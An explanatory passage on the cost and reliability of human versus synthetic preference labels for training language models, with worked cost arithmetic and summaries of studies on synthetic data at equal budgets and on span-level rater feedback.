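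Cheaper labels save money only if the price per label falls by a larger factor than the number of labels needed rises. Suppose an expert label costs $10 and identifies the better response 80 percent of the time, while a general rater's label costs about $1.30 and does so 65 percent of the time. If their mistakes are random, matching the reliability of one expert label takes about 5.7 general labels, which cost $7.40. If general raters are right only 60 percent of the time, it takes 13.5 labels, which cost about $17.60. This calculation does not apply to mistakes that the general raters share.

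Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal cost, training three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For $1,000, they could buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness. Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000, but adding more stopped helping after a few hundred dollars. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best results from synthetic data on helpfulness, but none did on summarization.

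These results support using synthetic data to get started, but they are weaker evidence about later rounds. The experiment began with models that had no preference training, so some of the early gain probably came from learning to answer in the right format. It used fixed data sets instead of fresh responses from each model. An AI judge scored the results, and it may share some preferences with the judge that labeled the synthetic data.

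Splitting the $13,000 between human and synthetic data did no better than spending it all on the better of the two. Human labels helped more when Xu and colleagues used them on examples the AI judge was likely to get wrong.

Developers can also ask raters for more information in each comparison. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters took only 9 percent longer to mark the passages they liked and disliked than to choose a response. Each comparison produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. All but one were synthetic pairs built from the disliked passages, so they are not equivalent to ten separate human judgments.
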